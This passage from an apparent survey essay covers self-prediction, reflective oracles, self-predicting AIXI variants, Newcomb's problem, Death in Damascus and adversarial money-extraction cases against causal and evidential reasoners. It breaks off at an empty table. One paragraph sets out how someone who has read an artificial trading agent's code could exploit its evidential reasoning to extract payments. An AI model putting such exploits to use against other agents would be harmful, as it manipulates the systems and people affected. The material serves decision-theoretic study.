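A colleague who sees which key the intelligence presses can write the correct answer in a notebook, as long as the notebook has no connection to the lamp. The lamp's behavior is therefore fully determined, and an outsider can predict it. The argument rules out only a correct prediction that the device receives before it acts. Rummens and Cuypers make a related distinction between external predictability, from outside the universe, and embedded predictability, by a system inside it.

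People can behave like the lamp. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, calls a person "contrapredictive" if proving a predictor wrong is worth more to them than the difference between their best and worst options. This is common in cards, business and war. He proposed an experiment for readers who doubted that a person can always defy a prediction. Someone announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of being what an omniscient psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched the psychologist's prediction is 1 in 1,024.

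Scriven also claimed that even a secret prediction can be impossible. Suppose the subject knows everything the predictor knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that the subject would choose one option, the subject could draw the same conclusion and choose another. So the information implies either a false prediction or none. Scriven concluded that determinism does not imply predictability in principle. He accepted that the choice has causes and that we could explain it exactly afterwards.

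Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, replied that this argument has a hidden premise that the predictor and the subject can both have enough time to finish their calculations. To predict the subject's choice, the predictor has to work through the subject's attempt to reconstruct the prediction, while the subject has to reconstruct the predictor's whole calculation. If the predictor has enough computing time to follow the subject's reasoning to its end, the subject cannot finish the reconstruction, and a secret prediction can be correct. If the subject has enough time instead, the predictor fails only for lack of computing time, and more of it would in principle solve the problem. Lewis and Richardson therefore treated Scriven's contradiction as a proof that the hidden premise is false.

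Their reply succeeds against the claim about secret predictions, but it does not help anyone who has to press one of the lamp's keys. The lamp receives the prediction directly, so it has nothing to calculate. An agent that forecasts its own act also has the prediction directly, so a contrapredictive agent cannot hold a definite and correct forecast of its act. However, as Scriven notes, the number of other predictors a subject can prove wrong is at most one less than the number of its options. If three people each predict a different one of three options, one of them will be right.

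### Does deliberation crowd out prediction?

Suppose a woman is choosing between tea and coffee and, like most agents, has no wish to defy a forecast. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi said that she should not believe, while she is choosing, that there is a 70 per cent chance she will take tea. Levi called this thesis "deliberation crowds out prediction".

The weak form of the thesis is that an agent does not give any of her options a probability of 0 or 1 while choosing among them. If she is certain that she will not take coffee, she has nothing left to decide. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, prefers the condition that every option remain a serious possibility for her. This condition is slightly weaker, because an event can have probability 0 without being ruled out. For example, a fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time. She may still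 be certain that she will take one drink or the other.

Under the strong form of the thesis, she should give her options no probabilities at all. Levi supports this with an argument about bets. Suppose she prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she takes tea. She can buy the ticket for 95 cents, take tea and gain five cents. The same plan is worthwhile at any price below $1, however undecided she felt a moment earlier. If the highest fair price measures her probability, she is certain that she will take tea. Coffee is then not an option under the weak thesis.

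This reasoning applies to every choice, so an agent's available options would always be exactly the ones it is rational to take. Principles of rational choice would then exclude nothing. Levi avoids this result by denying that a deliberating agent assigns its options probabilities that also set its betting rates.

Spohn and Levi also argue that such probabilities are useless. To evaluate tea, the woman multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability *given that she takes tea*, and adds up the results:

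value of tea = Σ P(outcome | tea) × value of outcome

She does the same for coffee and compares the totals. Neither calculation uses the probability that she will take tea. Levi concedes that she could still assign that probability without contradicting herself. The strong thesis, as he defends it, is therefore advice about what a theory of choice should include, and it does not show that self-prediction is impossible.

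### The case for keeping the probabilities

In *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?*, Rabinowicz (2002) rejects the conclusion that Spohn and Levi drew from the arguments from betting and uselessness. Offering an agent a ticket that pays $50 if she takes coffee might persuade her to choose coffee. The bet would then no longer measure how likely she was to choose it, but that probability may still exist, just as water has a temperature before a thermometer heats it.

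Levi answered that a bet on tea "on its own", with the choice of drink set aside, makes sense only when the woman is not deliberating. This is a good reason not to use bets to measure her beliefs about a choice she is still making. But it doesn't show that she has no such beliefs unless we define belief by betting, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did in 1926.

In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) find that in Ramsey's model, agents cannot assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating about them. A bet on one's own current act just adds a fixed reward to that act, so the agent's response to the bet reveals a preference, not how probable the agent thinks the act is. Ramsey distinguished discovering whether something is true from making it true. He allowed that people can treat their own future acts as something to discover, as when someone wonders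 whether they will be able to keep up an effort.

James Joyce, whose theory Liu and Price compare with Ramsey's, agrees that it is always a fallacy to argue "I am likely to do this, so I should". But he thinks we need probabilities for acts to explain how people make decisions. In his view, part of deciding to take tea is coming to believe that you will take it, and this belief is self-fulfilling. An agent can therefore become more confident that she will take tea because it looks better to her as she deliberates, without any new evidence about her habits. Joyce also holds that a free agent may ignore evidence about how likely she is to perform an act, but only while she is deliberating about that act.

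Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation welcomes prediction*, rejects the thesis altogether and argues that gaps in an agent's probabilities would cause trouble throughout probability theory. In one example, which Liu and Price (2019) quote in *Heart of DARCness*, he is deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq. If he has no probability for choosing Iraq, he cannot have one for her worrying either. His probabilities would also vanish when he began to deliberate and reappear when he finished, which breaks the usual rule that probabilities change in response to new evidence. And if he had estimated what a stranger would choose and then discovered that he was the stranger, it would be odd if the estimate had to disappear.

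Liu and Price reply that such gaps are ordinary. For example, a detective was 75 per cent sure that the butler was guilty and is now thinking through new evidence. Saying she is still 75 per cent sure would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. One could also say that she keeps the old probability until she has a new one. Liu and Price accept both descriptions and consider the choice between them mostly a matter of wording.

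They extend this diagnosis to much of the dispute. Suppose a phone uses its owner's messages and purchases to keep forecasting what she will do. If "the agent" means the owner and phone together, the agent predicts its act while deliberating, but the example gives no reason to say this of the owner alone. Similarly, Joyce counts an intention as partly a belief and Ramsey puts it in a separate category, but they agree that past evidence does not settle a current choice.

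Liu and Price explain this agreement with an idea from the philosopher Richard Moran. If you ask someone whether she believes it is raining, she considers the weather, not her own mind. Likewise, if you ask what she is going to do now, she considers what would be best to do. Suppose a guesthouse owner asks whether you will have toast, and also whether you expect to order it today. If you are still deciding, you can answer the second question only by answering the first.

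This is convincing for toast, where the decision settles the matter, but less so for a hard undertaking. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses Berislav Marušić's case of someone who has kept 30 per cent of past exercise resolutions and is considering training for a marathon. She compares it with a case in which the runner would certainly train but has only a 30 per cent chance of getting a place in the entry lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases, but according to Vavova the runner should not view them the same way, because whether to give up training is up to the runner and the lottery result is not.

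Vavova does not conclude that the record is irrelevant. A smoker who knows how often people fail to quit can choose a calmer time and arrange support. Much of the difficulty also goes away if we separate today's decision to register from the hundred mornings of training that follow, because the training consists of future acts, and Ramsey, Levi and Joyce all allow an agent to have probabilities for future acts. The remaining worry is that a runner who treats the 30 per cent as a fixed fact about the world may give up because of it.

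### How a reflective oracle answers the agent that does the opposite

Designers of formal agents often want an agent to assign probabilities to its own acts, since other agents will be predicting them. The lamp example shows why this is difficult. A program that could calculate its own output could then do the opposite. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed the *reflective oracle* as a way around this problem.

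In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they could not compute for themselves. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question names a program and a number p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. For programs that always finish, the oracle follows these rules:

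- If the probability is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is less than p, it answers no.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

Now let q be the probability that a contrary program outputs 1. The program queries whether q > 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no.

1. Suppose q is greater than 1/2. The oracle answers yes, so the program always outputs 0. Then q is 0, which contradicts the assumption.
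2. Suppose q is less than 1/2. The oracle answers no, so the program always outputs 1. Then q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. Suppose q is exactly 1/2. The oracle may now answer at random. If it says yes half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, and q is 1/2 as assumed.

If the program queries the oracle about 0.3 instead, the same steps leave only q = 0.3, so the oracle must return yes 70 per cent of the time. The probability of a yes therefore depends on how the program uses the answer. A theorem related to Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of probabilities works for all programs and queries at once.

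The random answers serve the same purpose as continuity did for public forecasts. The contrary program switches abruptly between its two outputs, so it would falsify any definite answer. But as the oracle's chance of answering yes rises from 0 to 1, the program's chance of outputting 1 falls smoothly from 1 to 0 through every value in between.

Scriven argued that a subject can defy statistical predictions as easily as definite ones. If he is predicted to do something r per cent of the time, he can do it (100 − r) per cent of the time. But that rule makes a prediction of 50 per cent correct. A subject could avoid this by always doing the thing when the predicted frequency is at most 50 per cent and never doing it otherwise. A program that relies on a reflective oracle cannot follow this second rule reliably, because when the frequency is exactly 50 per cent, the oracle's answer does not indicate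 whether it is above 50 per cent.

An agent can also use the oracle to choose, by asking which of two acts has the higher expected reward and following the answer. If the two are tied, the answer may be random, but either act is equally good for the agent. The agent can use the oracle to learn the probability of each of its acts, but not how the random draw will turn out. So the oracle does not refute the argument about the lamp, which was about definite predictions.

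### Versions of AIXI that predict themselves

AIXI, the ideal agent that weighs all computable environments, is not computable, so the worlds it considers do not include any that contain AIXI. The version that also predicts its own actions, which Wyeth and Hutter call "joint AIXI", has a similar problem because its actions come from planning, not from the probabilities it uses to predict them. Wyeth and Hutter could not find a useful guarantee about the actions, so their proof that joint AIXI's predictions can go wrong assumes that an adversary picks the actions.

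Wyeth and Hutter also prove a more encouraging result. The agent's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. If we rescale them to add up to 1, the agent learns to predict the percepts of any deterministic environment, whatever actions the adversary picks. It is an open problem whether this extends to environments that involve chance, and they think it unlikely. The result covers only percepts, so it doesn't guarantee that the agent will predict its own actions well.

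Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares developed reflective AIXI, which avoids the mismatch by giving both the agent and the environments access to a reflective oracle. The agent is then no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it has no reason to treat its own actions as an adversary's. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent approach, partly because a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle on the right values. The approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

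Another version, Self-AIXI, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment. It plans only one step ahead and relies on its prediction of what it will do afterwards. Its guarantees assume that the policies it considers include an optimal one. Wyeth and Hutter say that reflective oracles make this easy to arrange, but they leave the proof for a separate paper.

Meulemans and colleagues extend self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes, including its own policy and the other agents, and predicts both its actions and its percepts. The central condition is that the agent initially gives the actual universe some positive probability, called a "grain of truth". By a classic theorem, its predictions of the entire future then converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1. The world need not be stationary, so the other agents may be learning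 too. The limit on the agent's total error grows only with the logarithm of the inverse of that initial probability, so starting at one in a million gives a limit only twice as high as starting at one in a thousand.

Providing a grain of truth is hard when agents predict each other. Suppose each of two agents has a list of policies the other might follow, and works out its own best policy from that list. Agent 1's best policy may be missing from agent 2's list. Adding it changes agent 2's beliefs and may change its best policy, which may then be missing from agent 1's list. To avoid this, each agent's list must already contain the best policy that the other works out from its own list.

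Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor with this property exists. They call it the Reflective Universal Inductor, and it can reason consistently about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They also prove that agents with a grain of truth approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal given that agent's beliefs. An equilibrium based on the true similarities between the agents requires further conditions.

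These results show that self-prediction and mutual prediction can be consistent. However, the universal agents consider every computable universe, update their beliefs exactly and have unlimited computation. Convergence also happens in the long run, so it does not guarantee an accurate forecast for any one choice, such as a person's only attempt at a marathon.

### What a verifier may ask for

A verifier can check whether an agent chose its best option using only the probability of each outcome given each option and the value of each outcome. It does not need to know how likely the agent thought it was to choose each option. The verifier can also reject any argument that an act is advisable because the agent will probably do it, since Levi and Joyce agree that this is never a reason.

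The value of a plan can depend on how likely the agent is to carry it out. Suppose registering for a marathon costs $100 and finishing it is worth $250 to the runner. If the runner has a 30 per cent chance of finishing, the expected value of registering is $75 − $100 = −$25. At 50 per cent, it is +$25. The verifier may therefore ask for the runner's record and for a reason to expect better this time.

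Using information about a predictor can also require an agent to assign probabilities to its current choice, as Levi points out. Suppose the interviewer who judges whether applicants will steal is right about 90 per cent of those she calls honest and 90 per cent of those she calls dishonest. An applicant wants to know how likely she is to call him honest if he is. If she calls half of all applicants honest, the answer is 90 per cent. But if she calls only a tenth of them honest, then 9 per cent of all applicants are honest and called honest, another 9 per cent are honest but called dishonest, and the answer is only 50 per cent. To work out the answer from her accuracy, the applicant needs a probability for her verdict, which implies a probability for his own honesty (50 per cent in the first case and 18 per cent in the second). A verifier can avoid this step by asking directly how often she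 calls honest applicants honest.

Some results in game theory also require agents to assign probabilities to their own acts. Robert Aumann's argument that rational players reach a certain kind of equilibrium assumes that they share prior probabilities for everyone's acts, including their own. Levi rejects the argument for this reason.

When a check does need self-forecasts, rewarding their accuracy can change the agent's choices. Suppose the woman forecasts a 70 per cent chance of tea and the verifier penalises her by the Brier rule. Her penalty is 0.09 if she takes tea and 0.49 if she takes coffee, which gives her an incentive of 0.40 to take tea. A safer method is to get forecasts from a separate model of the agent, such as the one on the phone, and keep them from the agent until it has acted. The verifier can then test whether the forecasts are calibrated over many choices. This works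 even for a contrapredictive agent, provided it cannot reconstruct the forecasts. If such an agent has to see the forecasts before it acts, no definite forecast would be correct, so the verifier can at most ask for probabilities.

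## What should an agent choose when its choice is evidence about its situation?

When the woman chooses between tea and coffee, an outcome may be more probable given tea because taking tea helps to cause it. Taking tea can also be evidence of something that has already happened, for example that a friend predicted her choice and baked a cake to go with it. Decision theorists disagree about whether such evidence should count in favor of an option, and a verifier has to assume an answer before it can judge some choices right or wrong.

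### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard example, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take either the opaque box alone or both boxes. Before the agent chooses, a predictor studies the agent and forecasts the choice. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecasts that the agent will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it forecasts that the agent will take both. The agent knows these rules and that the predictor is usually right.

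| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let R be the probability that the forecast is right, whichever option the agent takes. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, works out the expected winnings given each choice:

given one box: R × 1,000,000

given both boxes: 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

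If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, the expected payoffs are $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If R is the probability that the predictor is right, one-boxing has the higher expected payoff whenever 2R × 1,000,000 is more than 1,001,000. This means R must be above 0.5005, so a predictor barely better than a coin toss is accurate enough. *Evidential decision theory* is the view that an agent should compare options in this way, using the probability of each outcome given that the agent takes the option.

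The argument for taking both boxes is that the money is already in place, so the agent's choice cannot change what the boxes contain. Let q be the agent's probability, while it deliberates, that the opaque box is full. Because the choice cannot affect the contents, the agent uses the same q for both options. Taking only the opaque box is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, however accurate the predictor is. *Causal decision theory* is the view that an agent should compare options by counting only what each would bring about, leaving its beliefs about everything else as they are.

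One option *dominates* another when it is better in every possible state of the world. Dominance is a bad guide if the agent can influence the state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that he should not study, because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying makes passing more likely. Two-boxers avoid this mistake because the agent's choice does not influence the forecast.

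### Getting rich and getting it right

In Newcomb's problem, people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while people who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats this as a sign that one-boxing is rational. Their theory evaluates the agent's way of deciding, which the predictor also studied, rather than the single act. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants in reply that one-boxers end up richer, but maintains that they choose irrationally because each could have had another $1,000 by taking both boxes.

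Causal theorists can agree that it is beneficial to become a one-boxer before the predictor arrives, because doing so influences the forecast. Many of them conclude that it is rational to acquire the disposition but not to act on it later. Resolving the dispute then depends on whether the verifier is checking the act, given the circumstances, or the disposition that led to them.

Causal theorists usually argue against the evidential theory by describing an imaginary world where smoking is harmless but a lesion causes both lung cancer and the urge to smoke. Smoking in that world is evidence of a higher cancer risk, since smokers are more likely to have the lesion. But an agent who enjoys smoking gains nothing by quitting, because quitting does not remove the lesion. Causal theorists say that leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake as quitting smoking in that world.

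Some evidential theorists answer that the smoker can notice her urge to smoke. Once she knows she has it, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion, so the evidential calculation also favors smoking. Ellery Eells applied this "tickle defense" to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's beliefs and desires caused both the forecast and the choice, and the agent knows what they are, then the choice adds no evidence about the forecast, and evidential theorists should also take both boxes. But the defense assumes that agents know their own motives well, and it fails if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does.

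*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes how somebody could exploit an evidential reasoner. An artificial agent that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4 per cent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who is known to be honest and has read the agent's code tells it that either there is no scandal and the agent will pay the researcher a large sum, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. Paying is now evidence that there is no scandal, so the agent pays if the sum is below $150 million, even though paying does nothing to prevent a scandal. Because the researcher can foresee that the agent will pay, the researcher can truthfully send this message whenever there is no scandal, which is almost always.

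### How the predictor does it

Neal argues that the debate has lasted 57 years because philosophers have left the predictor's method vague. A realistic predictor could sort people into categories, such as college graduates with high blood pressure, and predict that each person will choose what most people in their category chose before. Groups differ in nearly every habit, so this should work better than chance, and the two theories conflict whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05 per cent.

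The conflict arises only if nothing else the agent knows changes the probability that the forecast is right given its choice. Neal shows that a story can easily break this condition. In a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger, an oracle who is right 99 per cent of the time asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant, who is one, knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, so she can infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty. Taking one box would no longer be evidence of a million dollars, and evidential theorists would also tell her to take both. If she had only just begun her studies and did not know what her fellow students do, her own choice could be evidence about them. But she might then regard herself as untypical, in which case her choice would again give her little evidence.

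In realistic cases that do meet the condition, Neal recommends taking both boxes. He thinks near-perfect forecasts, however, would require simulating the agent's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. If the right kind of processing is enough for consciousness, the simulated person would have the same experiences as the real one, so an agent in front of the boxes could not tell which she was. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks this is only 1 per cent likely and cares about what the real person wins. Taking one box then adds $10,000 to the expected winnings through its effect on the forecast and subtracts $990 for the 99 per cent chance that she is the real person and gives up $1,000, so causal reasoning favors taking one box.

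Neal concludes that causal decision theory gives the right answer in every version. The simulation argument concerns human agents, and it depends on a disputed view of consciousness and on what a simulated person would care about. A predictor who has read the code of a short program may be able to work out what it will do without creating anything that could mistake itself for the program, in which case the original disagreement returns.

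### Death in Damascus

Causal reasoners know what they want to do in Newcomb's problem, but Allan Gibbard and William Harper published a harder case for them in 1978. In *Death in Damascus*, a man meets Death in the street and learns that Death will come for him tomorrow. He can stay in Damascus or ride to Aleppo. Death follows an appointment book written weeks ago from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies if and only if the book names the city he will be in.

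If the man leans toward Aleppo, that is evidence that the book says Aleppo, so he would do better to stay in Damascus. But if he expects to stay, the book probably says Damascus, and he would do better to leave. Each option looks worse once he expects to take it. An evidential reasoner doesn't have this problem. His chance of survival is equally low given either choice, so he stays at home if the camel costs anything.

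Andy Egan's assassin example has the same form. The assassin wants to shoot, but he knows that people who pull the trigger in his situation tend to have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Egan argued that causal decision theory wrongly implies that the assassin should shoot, because it doesn't count shooting as evidence about his aim.

### Remedies for unstable choices

Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, proposed that agents choose only *ratifiable* options, those that still look best once the agent supposes it has chosen them. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, explains that examples like Newcomb's had convinced Jeffrey that his usual calculation does not always identify the best choice. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. If you have decided to take one box, the opaque box is probably full, so taking both would probably get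 you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If you have decided to take both, the opaque box is probably empty, but taking both still gets you $1,000 instead of nothing.

James Joyce objects that the reason for caring about ratifiability is itself causal, so evidential theorists cannot use the test to avoid relying on causation. The main difficulty is that the test does not always single out one option. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, and other problems have several ratifiable options. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett therefore propose comparing degrees of ratifiability.

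In a variant from Bell and colleagues, escaping Death is worth 10, meeting him in Damascus is worth 0, and meeting him in Aleppo is worth 5. If the man expects to be in Aleppo and trusts the prediction completely, Aleppo is worth 5 less than Damascus. If he expects to be in Damascus, Damascus is worth 10 less than Aleppo. Aleppo is closer to being ratifiable, so under this rule he should go there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Jack Spencer's objection that the rule sometimes forbids the option the agent will take, even though that option has better prospects than any other given that the agent takes it.

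Brian Skyrms and Eells instead studied how an agent's probabilities change as it deliberates. This requires the agent to have probabilities for its own acts, which Levi denies. Let a be the man's probability of going to Aleppo, and suppose he always gives probability a to the book's naming Aleppo. In the variant above, Aleppo is worth 10 − 5a and Damascus is worth 10a. If he starts undecided at a = 1/2, Aleppo is worth 7.5 and Damascus 5, so he becomes more inclined to go. If a then rises as far as 0.8, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 8, so he becomes less inclined to go. At a = 2/3 both are worth about 6.67, and he has no reason to change a.

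Frank Arntzenius and Joyce accept that rational deliberation can end in such a balance. However, the man must still either go to Aleppo or stay. Once he sets out, he has strong evidence that Death is waiting ahead, and he wishes he had stayed. Arntzenius counts this regret against the choice, but Joyce does not. Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both accounts because they think deliberation should settle on an option.

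The man could put the balance into practice by letting a random device choose the city. In the original story, if he tosses a coin and Death cannot foresee how it will land, he survives half the time. Tossing the coin is also ratifiable, since neither city looks better once he has decided to toss. Players of games such as matching pennies also reach an equilibrium by randomizing.

A predictor who cannot foresee the result of a coin toss may still foresee the agent's decision to toss the coin. Nozick stipulated that the opaque box stays empty if the agent randomizes. Neal finds this as arbitrary as leaving it empty because the agent used logarithms. He also shows that randomizing can change the problem. Suppose half of all agents take one box with probability 0.8 and the rest with probability 0.2. A predictor who can tell the groups apart predicts each group's more likely choice and is right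 80 per cent of the time. But an agent who has settled on 0.8 already knows that the prediction was "one box", so the result of its random choice gives it no further evidence about whether the opaque box contains the money.

Another remedy is to follow the policy that would have seemed best before the prediction was made. In Newcomb's problem, that policy is to take one box, since the policy influences the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) point out in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* that it is unclear how early the policy should be evaluated. Suppose the agent follows the plan it would have wanted to commit to before its first decision in the problem. On Thursday it decides whether to eat a peppermint, on Friday the predictor scans its brain, and on Saturday it faces the boxes. Under this rule, it takes one box. If it had no decision to make about the peppermint,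 its first decision would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes. A causal theorist is unlikely to accept that a decision about a peppermint should make this difference.

### The adversarial offer

Two-boxers can say that Newcomb's problem offers them only $1,000, which they take. Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed a case where causal reasoners make a purchase that loses money on average, although they could decline it. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Both know that her predictions are right with probability 0.75, and the buyer cannot randomize in a way that she can't predict.

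The buyer's causal calculation goes as follows.

1. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. They add up to 1.
2. Box 1 holds money unless she predicted he would buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. For box 2 the chance is p₀ + p₁.
3. These chances add up to 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes therefore has a chance of 1/2 or more.
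4. That box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 to him, and declining is worth nothing. He buys.

Given that he buys a particular box, however, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted this and left the box empty. He therefore loses $0.25 on average (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). He agrees with this figure as soon as he has paid, and he could have foreseen that he would. An evidential reasoner uses the same figure before paying, so he declines to buy.

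Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and can't bind himself to decline. He treats this future purchase like any other event he can predict, so he expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have refused both offers and kept his money.

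### What causal theorists can reply

A seller who predicts the buyer correctly only 51 per cent of the time can still profit by putting $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values at least one box at a cent more than its price, but loses about a cent per purchase on average. This weakens the objection a causal theorist might make that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. People are at least this predictable in some games. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61 per cent more often than it lost. If the buyer were a deterministic program, a seller with its source code could predict it perfectly.

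If the buyer can toss a coin unseen, he may avoid the loss, since the seller cannot foresee which box he will buy. But causal decision theory does not require him to toss it, because it makes him at best indifferent between tossing it and buying the box he thinks is better. If the seller can see him toss the coin and empties the boxes when he does, a causal reasoner will buy a box without tossing it, as before.

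Others might say that the theory was never meant for such cases, so testing it on them is unfair. But anyone who says this can't easily use Newcomb's problem to argue for the theory, because Newcomb's problem is so similar to these cases.

A causal theorist could also accept the losses. Many hold that rationality applies to single choices, so a sequence is rational if each choice in it is. Evidential reasoners are also inconsistent over time. If both of Newcomb's boxes were transparent, they would pay beforehand to commit to one-boxing, then want to take both after seeing the contents. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the agent in this case learns something between the two choices, because it sees the money. Between Monday and Tuesday, the buyer learns nothing and loses no control over the boxes. Even if we set the two-day version aside, the buyer still loses a quarter on average by accepting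 the single offer.

Ratifiability does not help here, because none of the three options is ratifiable. If the buyer expects to decline, both boxes are probably full, and he would rather buy. Choosing a policy on Monday saves him the $0.20, but it makes no difference to the single offer, where he makes only one decision.

The most promising repair lets the buyer hold several probability distributions at once. Under one of them box 1 is probably empty, and under another box 2 is. If he judges each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it, he declines both. He can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is $1,000 better under every distribution. But he must give up the principle, attractive to many, that a rational agent should accept at least one of two complementary bets. Oesterheld and Conitzer call their example "devastating" for orthodox causal theory. The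 example seems at least to show that a causal reasoner needs either unpredictable choices or a different way of handling uncertainty.

### Learning from rewards

An agent can learn by trial and error without a theory of choice. It estimates the average reward of each action and increasingly takes the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied how such *value-based* learners behave when rewards depend on the policy as well as the action. In their version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with probability p. One-boxing pays 10 if the forecast was "one box" and 0 otherwise, and two-boxing pays 15 if the forecast was "one box" and 5 otherwise.

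Under a fixed policy that one-boxes with probability p, one-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10p. The learner always finds two-boxing better by 5, so it does more of it. But the policy's average reward is 5 + 5p, which falls as the learner two-boxes more. If the learner settles on always two-boxing, it earns 5 per round, half of what it would earn by always one-boxing.

This follows from a general theorem. Suppose a learner comes to choose only the actions it rates highest, and its ratings become accurate whenever its policy settles down. If the policy converges, it must converge to a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the learner still takes is among the best available given that policy. Otherwise the learner would eventually rate a better action higher and switch to it. A ratifiable policy exists whenever the rewards and the system's other responses vary continuously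 with the policy, by another fixed-point theorem. It can be far from the best policy, as in Newcomb's problem, or the best one, as in Death in Damascus.

Learners do not always reach a ratifiable policy. In Death in Damascus, the ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that takes the action it rates highest, except in a small, shrinking share of random trials, never mixes evenly, so it cannot converge. Bell and colleagues also tested a rule that makes an action more probable the higher the learner rates it. In the variant where Aleppo is less bad, this learner reliably reached the best policy, going to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided it became less random slowly enough. They also constructed a problem with three actions where this learner almost surely never converges, because its experience pushes it away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets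 close.

These results depend on what the predictor can foresee. If it foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, including the acts that the learner picks at random, the learner faces an ordinary learning problem. With the original payoffs and 90 per cent accuracy, one-boxing would bring $900,000 on average and two-boxing $101,000, so the learner would come to take one box. If the predictor knows only the policy, an occasional experiment with two-boxing earns the extra reward without changing the forecast. Learning therefore matches the evidential recommendation in the first case and the causal one in the second, so a verifier can't determine from the learner's record alone which recommendation is right.

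### Judging policies by their worst case

A learner can avoid this trap by comparing whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents a small agent that does this. *Infra-Bayesianism* is a theory of how to make decisions under uncertainty when an agent has no good basis for assigning probabilities. The agent keeps a set of hypotheses, scores each policy by how well it does under the hypothesis that is worst for it, and picks the policy with the highest score. This resembles the repair for the adversarial offer, except that the agent's expectations may also depend on the policy it is considering.

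In one version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1, and the opaque box holds $10 if the predictor forecasts one-boxing and nothing otherwise. The predictor reads the agent's probability of one-boxing and forecasts with an accuracy α between 0.5 and 1. Each percentage point added to that probability raises the expected contents of the opaque box by 10(2α − 1) cents and lowers the expected payoff from the transparent box by one cent, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box above this value and two below it, which earned it the best possible reward.

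Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn in this experiment. The agent was also certain how the predictor worked, so the worst case did not matter. Any agent that compared policies using the same model would have chosen the same way. The experiment confirms that the program computes what it should, but a causal theorist can still object to a model in which the agent can choose its policy after the predictor has read it.

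Their other experiments test the worst-case rule itself, in systems that do not respond to the agent's policy. The agent repeatedly chose between two levers. The first gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3, and the second gave the same reward with probability 0.7. In "risky" worlds, the second lever could also cause a loss of 1,000. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with agents that average over a prior probability of being in a risky world. Regret is how much less reward an agent gets than it would by following the best policy for the world it is in.

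| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
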